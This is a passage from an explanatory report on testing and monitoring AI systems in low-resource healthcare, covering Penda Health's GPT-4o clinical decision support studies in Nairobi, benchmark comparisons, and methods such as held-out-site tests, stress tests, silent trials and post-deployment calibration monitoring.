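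Prevalence is harder to convey to the model. The diagnosis prompt includes an instruction to consider local disease patterns "without over-indexing on tropical diseases". This may make the model mention malaria less often, but it doesn't provide the current malaria rate among feverish children at a particular clinic.

Local instructions in the prompt can also mislead the model. Agweyu and colleagues describe a case in which the model's advice echoed the wording of its prompt instead of addressing what the patient needed. Changing the prompt also cannot make up for a symptom that the clinician did not record.

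### Testing the first version

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and the prompt did not include Kenyan guidelines. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases, scoring the advice from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The advice scored 5 in 64 cases, 4 in 21 and 3 in 14, and the team could not assess the remaining case. Finding no harmful advice in 99 cases suggests that the true rate was below about 3%.

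An outside panel of doctors practising in Kenya found more problems when it assessed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 for Agweyu and colleagues' safety review. The panel judged 99% of the responses to be fully or mostly in line with local guidelines, but found a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

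Clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of the consultations. According to the review, they at least partly followed 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. Most of the responses that raised major safety concerns involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the notes. Clinicians could follow such advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually meant changing the plan. The difference therefore does not necessarily mean that they preferred bad advice.

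### Errors with and without the tool

For the second version, released in January 2025, Penda added local guidelines and made the checks automatic. It gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in "shadow mode", checking notes without showing the results.

Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated 5,666 randomly chosen records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the share of visits with a clinically meaningful error. The first two columns of figures are calculated from the reported relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. The last two columns group the visits by the tool's final colour for each area, whether or not the clinician could see it.

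| Area | Without the tool | With the tool | Final colour green | Final colour red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 14.5% | 33.3% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 30.7% | 29.4% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 20.5% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 33.6% | 68.1% |

The tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. Its colours were informative about history, diagnosis and treatment, but not about tests. Even for treatment, green was weak reassurance, because the physicians found errors in a third of the visits marked green.

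Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). This disagreement makes individual ratings unreliable but should not favour either group.

A more serious concern is that the physicians rated notes, not patients. The tool encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the median note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note may look better even if the patient receives the same care. That could explain much of the improvement in history-taking, but it explains the fall in inappropriate prescriptions less convincingly. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

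Coaching seems to have mattered a lot. In the first month, the relative reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which could easily be due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Over the next seven weeks, the reduction was 12.7%. Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts in the first place, which suggests they were learning from it.

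Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, and fewer than 40% answered. Among these patients, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients' behaviour did not reliably indicate the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely than other patients to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

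### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial of whether the tool benefited patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it from April to July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group patients were in called them 3 and 14 days after their visits. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported cases.

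The trial measured the accuracy of the advice, clinicians' decisions and patients' health separately.

| What the trial measured | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice:** red alerts judged safe and appropriate | 91.8% of 1,000 | – |
| **Advice:** red alerts judged unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% of 1,000 | – |
| **Decisions:** red alerts followed fully / partly / not at all | 19.5% / 57.3% / 23.2% | – |
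| **Decisions:** antibiotics prescribed to patients with a fever | 76% | 79% |
| **Health:** treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| **Health:** death or hospital admission | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The first figure resembles a positive predictive value because it covers only cases in which the tool raised a red alert. It doesn't measure how many errors the tool missed.

The physicians judged the clinician's response to the alert unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians had ignored the advice entirely in only 232 cases, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the 716. In many of these, they probably fixed one problem and left another.

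The evidence that the tool changed decisions comes mainly from ratings of the notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. But the trial found no clear difference in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these comparisons were small, and the one for antibiotics included only 315 patients. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

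The raw figures show about 1.5 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate is 5 fewer, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Adjustment was sensible because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and only 401 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is true in absolute terms, because failures were rare, but the results are compatible with the tool reducing the odds of failure by almost half.

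### Why better notes may not mean better health

Most patients in primary care recover within two weeks even if their treatment is imperfect. In the earlier study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, but only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure, so most of those errors can't have led to failure within 14 days.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. It was designed to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Suppose failures instead fell by 13%, as treatment errors had in the earlier study, from 2% to 1.74%. With the same allowance for clustering by clinician (a factor of 1.5) and the same 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of patients needed in each group would be

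1.5 × 7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.0174 × 0.9826) / 0.0026² ≈ 64,000,

or almost 130,000 in total.

Other features of the trial may have reduced the difference between the groups. Half of the clinicians in the earlier study had used the tool until four days before the trial began, so some of the comparison group may already have learned from it. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the larger improvement in the earlier study came after coaching.

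Some benefits could take longer than 14 days to appear. In Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri says she would have missed an infant's heart defect without the tool. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. If Njeri had sent the child home, the trial might not have recorded a failure, because the child could have seemed well two weeks later. The trial could easily miss this kind of benefit, though one case doesn't show how often the tool helps.

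### Other models, regions and languages

Other language models have done well on Kenyan questions without detailed local instructions. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 507 scenarios written by Kenyan nurses. The prompt told each model only to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines where appropriate. Family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. For agreement with medical guidelines, the models averaged 4.25 to 4.72, while Kenyan doctors averaged 2.86.

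The comparison probably makes the models look better than they are. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, and they wrote their answers by hand in 10 to 15 minutes each. The scenarios were also in English and came with a clear question, whereas Penda's notes are full of abbreviations and omissions.

Region and language can still affect how well a model performs. A Rwandan evaluation, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* (2026), notes that models perform differently on African medical exam questions than on American ones, even when both are in English. It suggests that differences in diseases, symptoms and health services explain part of the gap. Mwaniki and colleagues report that models in the Rwandan study scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English.

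That drop is much smaller than the gap between the models and the Kenyan doctors, but it could still reflect serious mistakes. An average fall of 0.25 points could mean that every answer was slightly worse, or that one answer in 12 fell from 5 to 2. The language gap matters less at Penda, where clinicians write their notes in English, than it would for a tool that patients used in their own language.

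### When the provider changes the model

The trial tested one version of GPT-4o, released in May 2025, with one set of instructions. Better models existed by the time the results were published. In its account of the Penda project, OpenAI reports that a later model, o3, scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, a test of health conversations. A newer model might catch more of the errors that GPT-4o marked green, but better advice would help less where clinicians already receive good advice and don't act on it.

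Changing the model could also create new problems. Penda adjusted its instructions to suit GPT-4o, and another model might produce far more red alerts from the same instructions, much as new versions of X-ray software shifted tuberculosis scores. Clinicians who saw too many alerts might start to ignore them. A more capable model could be too slow, and speed was one of Penda's reasons for choosing GPT-4o.

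Penda could use shadow mode to compare a new model with the old one on the same live notes, then ask doctors to review visits where the two models gave different colours. It may have to do this on its own initiative, because Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit.

Another option is an open-weight model, which a clinic can download and run on its own server. Mwaniki and colleagues tested two, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, and both scored far above the doctors on most measures. The provider could not replace such a model without the clinic's agreement, and an internet failure might not stop it. But Penda would need to maintain the server, keep a local copy of the patient records and decide for itself when the model was out of date.

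## Tests that can be run before deployment

Penda could test a new language model in shadow mode because it already had a working system and doctors to review the results. Many clinics and farm services have neither, so they need to know how much they can learn from cheaper tests. The table lists seven tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | What it needs | What it cannot detect |
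|---|---|---|
| Hold out whole sites | The developer's own data | Conditions found at none of those sites |
| Stress tests | Difficult or altered inputs, ideally several trained copies | Problems nobody thought to test |
| Simulated camera faults | The field camera and some labelled images | Changes in patients, crops or disease |
| Accuracy estimates without labels | Unlabelled field data | Changes in the correct answer |
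| Local labelled sample | Many cases with confirmed answers | Failures in small groups; later changes |
| Silent trial | A full installation at the site | How staff respond to the output |
| Equipment and workflow trial | Staff, devices and clinic time | Wrong answers from the model |

### Holding out whole sites, countries or seasons

Developers with data from several places can leave each place out of training in turn and test the model on its data, as Adjei did with maize yields. The same method works for cameras, survey years and growing seasons. It takes only computing time, but the developers must not use the held-out data for anything else, such as choosing a threshold.

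*Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to childhood anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin in the blood. It used national surveys of 68,856 children aged 6 to 59 months in 16 countries. The models predicted anaemia from facts such as the child's age and height, the mother's education, household wealth and altitude. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, LightGBM and XGBoost combine many decision trees, and TabPFN is a network pretrained on artificial tables of data. The table shows AUCs averaged across the 16 countries.

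| Model | Trained and tested in the same country | Tested in a country left out of training | Worst country left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.664 | 0.633 | 0.495 (Bolivia) |
| LightGBM | 0.665 | 0.621 | 0.569 (Ghana) |
| XGBoost | 0.673 | 0.626 | 0.576 (Liberia) |
| TabPFN | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.585 (Liberia) |

On average, AUC fell by only 0.03 to 0.06 when models were applied in a new country. Logistic regression had the smallest drop and the highest average AUC in new countries, but in Bolivia it did no better than guessing. A logistic regression trained in Bolivia had an AUC of 0.677. The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.58 to 0.69 for new countries, which excludes the transferred model's result in Bolivia.

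Altitude may explain logistic regression's result in Bolivia. It was one of the strongest predictors, and much of Bolivia is very high. Logistic regression gives each extra 100 metres the same effect, so a trend fitted mainly in lower countries can produce extreme predictions in the Andes. Decision trees do not extend a trend beyond the altitudes in their training data, and both tree models had AUCs above 0.65 in Bolivia. Brima and colleagues did not test this explanation.

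A model can score low in a new country for reasons other than distribution shift. All four models did poorly on Liberia when it was left out of training (0.58 to 0.59), but models trained on Liberian data did little better (0.53 to 0.61). The survey questions may contain too little information about anaemia there.

Brima and colleagues conclude that the country matters more than the choice of model. This is true on average but would be misleading for Ghana, where logistic regression had an AUC of 0.668 and LightGBM 0.569.

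They also trained models on one country at a time and tested each on the other 15. Models trained in Ghana, Guatemala or Haiti transferred fairly well, while those trained in Armenia or Jordan often did badly, with some AUCs as low as 0.40. Good transfer from one country to another did not guarantee good transfer in the reverse direction. *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts for the responsible deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023) reports the same asymmetry in a system that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals. Models trained at academic hospitals worked well at community hospitals, but those trained at community hospitals transferred badly to academic ones. Developers should therefore test in the direction of intended use, for example by training on city hospitals and testing on rural clinics.

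A device test should cover every task the system performs. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, compared two retinal cameras in 8,524 Brazilian patients. Images from the Nikon were more than twice as likely to have inadequate quality, though refurbished Canons cost more than twice as much. The difference in accuracy between cameras varied substantially across 12 diagnostic tasks, and neither sharper images nor a different classifier reliably removed it.

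The main limitation of testing on held-out clinics is that clinics contributing research data tend to have working equipment and staff with time to spare. Even the worst held-out clinic may be better run than the one that buys the system.

### Stress tests and underspecification

Several rules can fit the training data equally well, so which one a model learns is partly luck. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much this underspecification matters.

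"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes a test of 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Copies that did slightly better on the ordinary images were not reliably better on the pixelated ones.

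D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model for diabetic retinopathy on retinal photographs from the United States and India. The copies had similar AUCs on 3,712 ordinary test images, but their AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Smaller test sets produce more variation by chance, but a statistical test that allowed for this still found a difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar types of camera, but differed clearly in how reliable their probabilities were for the new type.

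A stress test checks a model on inputs chosen to expose such differences. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds:

- A stratified test compares performance between groups, such as older and younger patients.
- A shifted test uses data that differ in a known way, such as images from another camera.
- A contrastive test changes one thing about an example and checks whether the answer changes when it should not. Photographing the same cervix twice, as in the repeatability tests above, is one version.

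Someone has to choose which conditions to test. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, suggests asking who appears in the data, who labelled them, when and where they were collected, and what incentives affected the collection. A nurse may be able to identify more of the relevant conditions than a machine learning engineer, for example by knowing that the examination room faces the afternoon sun.

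Developers should run the tests on several separately trained copies of the model. If the results vary widely, the training data do not determine how the model will behave under those conditions, and the developers need more varied data. They can also pick the copy that does best, but should then confirm its performance on new images, because the best of ten copies will look better than it is. A buyer usually receives only one copy but can still stress-test it. Retraining in effect produces another random copy, so the buyer should repeat the tests after every update, even if the ordinary test score has not changed.

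### Simulating the field camera

Developers can alter existing labelled images to resemble those from a phone or clinic camera. The alterations are more realistic if they match measurements of the actual device, which can be simple to take. *DiffPhysCam* (2025), which describes a camera simulator, used photographs of a pile of white paper to measure how much the picture darkened towards the edges, a slanted high-contrast pattern to measure blur, and a colour chart to measure noise.

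To measure noise, a tester photographs each patch of the chart many times and calculates the mean and variance of its pixel values. In unprocessed sensor data, these follow roughly a straight line:

variance = a × mean + b

A camera's noise can be modelled as variance = a × mean + b, where the first term comes from random variation in the arriving light and b comes from the camera's electronics. Suppose a dark patch has a mean of 20 and a variance of 14, and a bright patch has a mean of 180 and a variance of 94. Then a is 0.5 and b is 4. The typical error is √14 = 3.7 on the dark patch and √94 = 9.7 on the bright one, or 19% and 5% of the signal. A simulator using these values will correctly make dark photographs grainier. Phones usually sharpen and compress their pictures afterwards, so the developer must add those steps too.

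More detailed simulators are available. The one in *HDR-Polar1K* (2026) accounts for the camera's gain, exposure time and sensor temperature. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) simulates motion blur and the black lines and white dots that appear as sensors age, which could be useful for clinics with old equipment.

However, a model that withstands simulated faults may not withstand real shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do better under shift as well, so they subtracted this effect:

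effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy expected from the ordinary test score

Effective robustness under simulated faults had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by closely following the procedure for the original one. Groh reports that models lost between 3% and 15% in accuracy on two test sets re-collected in this way, with no obvious change in the pictures. Developers cannot simulate this kind of shift because they do not know what changed.

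Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested models that label each part of a street scene, and found a correlation of 0.76 between average performance on simulated faults and in real bad weather and darkness. Their method probably explains part of the disagreement, because they did not subtract the effect of ordinary accuracy, and good models do well on both tests. Their simulations also imitated some of the real conditions directly. Even so, the correlation varied widely, from 0.87 for snow to 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between simulated changes in brightness and real night scenes.

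Simulation is better at revealing weaknesses than at showing that a model is safe. A model that loses half its sensitivity under a realistic amount of blur is not ready, but one that keeps its sensitivity may still fail for other reasons.

Photographing labelled pictures with the camera that will be used in practice removes some of the guesswork about how it will affect a model's results. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them under different lighting and camera settings. Standard digital alterations did not reproduce the resulting shifts. The best settings for the model were not always those that looked best to people, and choosing settings to suit the model let a small network perform about as well as much larger ones. A farm service could run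 a similar test with its own phones and printed photographs of leaves. The printed leaves would be flat and already in focus, so the test would not show how well farmers can photograph a real plant.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A clinic can collect thousands of unlabelled images in a few weeks and use them to estimate a model's accuracy in several ways. The simplest is to average the model's confidence in its chosen answers. If its probabilities are reliable, an average of 92% means that about 92% of those answers are correct. But D'Amour and colleagues found that retinal models' probabilities could be reliable for familiar cameras and unreliable for a new one, which could make this estimate wrong.

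Developers can also compare two copies of a model. When two copies give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half the rate at which they disagree. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, pairs of copies disagreed on 51% of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, and on 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. The increase correctly indicated a problem, but it implied only that the error rate was at least 25%, when the true rate was 74%. Copies often make the same mistake, especially if they have learned the same shortcut.

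Another method predicts a model's accuracy under shift from its ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that this worked almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 for models without special training. But fitting a line between the two accuracies requires labelled results from many models under the same shift, which a new clinic does not have. The line also covers models of very different quality, so it is little help in choosing between two good ones.

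Software that detects unfamiliar inputs does not test whether the model will classify them correctly. Baek and colleagues found that its scores for their photographs covered the whole range from familiar to unfamiliar. Rejecting every shifted photograph would discard many that the model could classify correctly, while accepting them all would let through many that it could not.

Some methods assume that only prevalence has changed. If q is the share of people flagged, the formula for the referral rate in the tuberculosis section gives

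prevalence = (q − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a system had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in its original tests, and now flags 11.6% of patients at a new clinic. The formula gives a prevalence of 7.8% and therefore a PPV of about 60%. But the system would flag the same share if prevalence were 2% and a new camera had lowered specificity to 90%, and the true PPV would then be 16%.

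No method that uses only unlabeled images can always estimate a model's accuracy correctly. If two clinics collect identical images but the correct labels differ, the method must give both clinics the same estimate, even though the model's accuracy may differ between them. These estimates are still useful for deciding where to collect labels first.

### A labelled sample from the site

The direct way to measure accuracy at a site is to collect cases there and confirm the correct answers. Suppose n people have the disease and the system detects each with probability p, its sensitivity. The number detected has a binomial distribution with variance np(1 − p), so the measured sensitivity has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). About 95% of such measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Setting this distance equal to the desired margin of error, d, gives

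d = 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n),

and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / d².

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 138 true cases, the figure Qin and colleagues gave for tuberculosis. At 2% prevalence, finding that many cases takes about 138 / 0.02 = 6,900 tests.

| Margin of error | True cases needed | People tested at 2% prevalence | People tested at 10% prevalence |
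|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 | 1,750 | 350 |
| 5 points | 138 | 6,900 | 1,380 |
| 3 points | 384 | 19,200 | 3,840 |

Specificity is much easier to measure because healthy people are plentiful. With 6,900 people, a specificity of 90% would have a margin of error of only 0.7 percentage points.

The formula requires a guess at the sensitivity before the test is run. If sensitivity turns out to be 70%, the margin of error with 138 cases is 7.6 points instead of 5. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but patients at the same clinic share a camera and an operator. If each clinic contributes m cases whose results have correlation r, the required number of cases rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 10 cases per clinic and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the programme needs about 262 cases.

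Taking cases from a referral hospital would be faster, but those patients have more advanced disease, so the measured sensitivity would be higher than in a village clinic.

Small samples can rule out very poor performance. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that marks possible errors in medical summaries written by language models. It needs at least 19 local examples to set its thresholds for missing information at their usual target of 15% risk, because if the true failure rate were 15%, the chance of 19 successes in a row would be 0.85¹⁹, or less than 5%. The guarantee assumes that later documents come from the same population. It also holds only on average, so it does not guarantee the same risk for any particular group of patients.

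The clinic can also use a labelled sample to set its own threshold, as tuberculosis programmes do, if it keeps some cases aside to check the result.

### A silent trial

A silent trial, like Penda's use of shadow mode, runs the system on live cases at the intended site without showing staff its answers. The site uses the software version, cameras, network and patient records planned for deployment. For each case, software stores the answer, the time taken, any missing inputs and the version number. Staff treat patients as usual, and the team later compares the stored answers with confirmed diagnoses.

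Running a system on incoming data without using its output can reveal problems that tests on stored images miss, such as laboratory results that arrive after the model has made its prediction. It also shows how many alerts staff would receive in a normal week. Because nobody acts on the output, the system cannot affect the outcomes used to judge it. Once a system is in use, a correct warning may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted illness, so the warning looks like a false alarm.

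The trial must allow enough time for outcomes to be confirmed. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, reports that confirmation took one to three days for a system that predicts transfers to intensive care, but two to eight weeks for one that supports outpatient diagnosis. A four-week trial of the second system would take up to 12 weeks to produce complete results.

Measuring sensitivity can take even longer. A clinic that screens 30 people a day would need 230 working days to screen 6,900. Most silent trials at a single clinic will therefore give a good estimate of the number of alerts but only a rough one of the number of missed cases. The team should also arrange confirmatory tests for a random sample of unflagged patients, as Chen and colleagues suggest for tuberculosis.

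A silent trial cannot show what staff will do with the output. In Nairobi, much of the language model's advice was sound, but clinicians often followed only part of it. The trial may also make image quality look worse than it would be in practice, because a nurse who does not see that a photograph was rejected has no reason to retake it. The team needs to agree beforehand what to do if the system flags a dangerous condition that the clinician seems to have missed, because staying silent to protect the experiment would put the patient at risk.

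### Testing the equipment and the workflow

*Assessment of the implementation context in preparation for a clinical study* (Castor, Saidu and colleagues, 2022) tested the practical side of cervical screening in Cape Town before the main trial of image classifiers. It compared a handheld colposcope with an ordinary Samsung phone. Two clinicians used the devices at a research site built from shipping containers beside a public clinic in Khayelitsha, a poor district of the city. Colposcopists then checked colposcope images from 75 women and phone images from 38 of them.

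| Share of images that were acceptable | Colposcope | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| In focus | 81% | 84% |
| Area where precancer usually starts visible | 88% | 97% |
| View not blocked | 79% | 87% |
| Full extent of any lesion visible | 63% | 53% |
| Free of glare | 100% | 24% |
| Acceptable on all five | 33% | 13% |

Most of these differences could be due to chance, but the difference in glare could not. The phone's flash could not replace the colposcope's built-in light. The clinicians tried a motorised stabiliser, but it was no easier to use than holding the phone by hand, and it did not keep the original images.

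The study found many practical problems, although the clinicians described both devices as easy to use. Frequent power cuts and Wi-Fi failures disrupted uploads from both. About 10% of colposcope uses involved a delay and a restart. Staff had to rearrange the room and label each patient's record before taking a picture, and they uploaded the phone images by hand. A labelling mistake could attach a correct result to the wrong woman, and measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal the error.

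Castor and colleagues did not run the classifier, so the study does not show whether glare would have changed its output. The study included only two clinicians at one site, so it is also weak evidence of how less experienced staff would manage. But it identified the lighting problem before the main trial began, when the team could still correct it.

A clinic can run a short rehearsal in a day. Staff could screen volunteers at the usual pace, first with everything working, then with the internet disconnected, and then on battery power. The most useful measure is the share of volunteers who leave with a usable result attached to the right record. The rehearsal costs less than tests of accuracy, so it can be done first.

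### Setting pass marks in advance

A team should write down the pass marks before seeing any results, because after months of work it can easily persuade itself that a sensitivity of 84% is close enough to a target of 90%. It should also write down in advance how it will count ungradable images and who will make the decision. The pass marks should apply at the threshold that staff will use.

Tests should set a minimum score for the worst site as well as for the average. Suppose the buyers of the anaemia model had required an average AUC of at least 0.62 across new countries and at least 0.55 in each one. All four models would have met the requirement for the average, but logistic regression, which had the best average, would have failed because its AUC in Bolivia was below 0.55. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues similarly argue for checking results by patient group, citing chest X-ray models that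 missed disease more often in underserved groups, and most often in people who belonged to several of them.

When a system is tested at many sites, the worst result will be low partly by chance. Suppose a system has a true sensitivity of 90% at all 16 sites, and each site has 20 true cases. The chance that the system detects 15 or fewer (75%) at a given site is 4.3%, so the chance that this happens at one or more of the 16 sites is 1 − 0.957¹⁶, or about 51%. A rule that rejected any system scoring 75% or less at any site would therefore reject this good system about half the time.

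Collecting 138 cases at every site would solve this, but at 2% prevalence it would require more than 110,000 people. A two-stage rule is more practical. First, the whole confidence interval for the combined result must be above the minimum. Then, any site below its own threshold must collect more cases before it can use the system. Sites can also have strict thresholds for results that do not depend on rare cases. For example, 300 patients are enough to measure a rejection rate of 20% to within 4.5 points.

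### What happens after deployment

Even a system that passes every test may get worse after deployment. Kopanitsa followed four systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table shows their results in validation, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
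| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Outcomes predicted from scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

The calibration slope compares predicted risks with actual outcomes on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes the logarithm of p / (1 − p). A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme. The deterioration system's intercept, which should be 0, also fell to −0.36. If both numbers come from the same fitted line, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have seen little change in the first six months, even though staff were already responding to inflated risks.

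An increase in missing inputs was associated with worse calibration in all four systems, whereas changes in patients' demographics had no clear association with calibration in any of them. This does not prove that missing data caused the decline, because other things may have changed over the same months. But hospitals can count missing inputs immediately, without waiting weeks for diagnoses.

These results support the objection that validation cannot foresee later changes. No test in 2019 could have measured the effect of COVID-19 on the Toronto system, which Subasri and colleagues found got worse during the pandemic. But later changes may not explain all of the decline in Kopanitsa's study. The average calibration slope was already 0.08 lower in the first three months of use, about a third of the eventual fall. The validation used stored data, so part of this gap may have existed on the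 first day, and a silent trial could have found it.

Validation also provides a baseline for later monitoring. Kopanitsa says it establishes a "baseline operating envelope", the range of behaviour that staff should expect. Staff can recognise an AUC of 0.78 as a warning only if they know that it used to be 0.82. They also need earlier values for the share of rejected images, the number of alerts and the time taken to return a result.

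Suppose a clinic's system rejected 20% of patients' images in the silent trial, and the clinic screens 500 people a month. The standard error of the monthly rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or 1.8 points. The clinic could investigate whenever the rate exceeds 25.4%, which is three standard errors above the baseline. A limit of 1.96 standard errors would detect smaller changes, but a programme with 20 clinics would then have a false alarm about every two months.

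The clinic can also keep its labelled local sample and run each software update on it before installation. This costs almost nothing once the labels exist. The developer should not have access to the sample. The test would reveal a change in the software's scores, but the clinic would still need random-sample audits to detect changes in its patients.

Buyers often plan how to purchase an AI system but not how to improve or retire it. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues cite a review of frameworks for buying and monitoring AI. Of those frameworks, 84% covered planning, 24% covered continuous improvement, and none explained when or how to retire a system. A purchase contract could specify which results would require a new local test and which would require the clinic to switch the system off.
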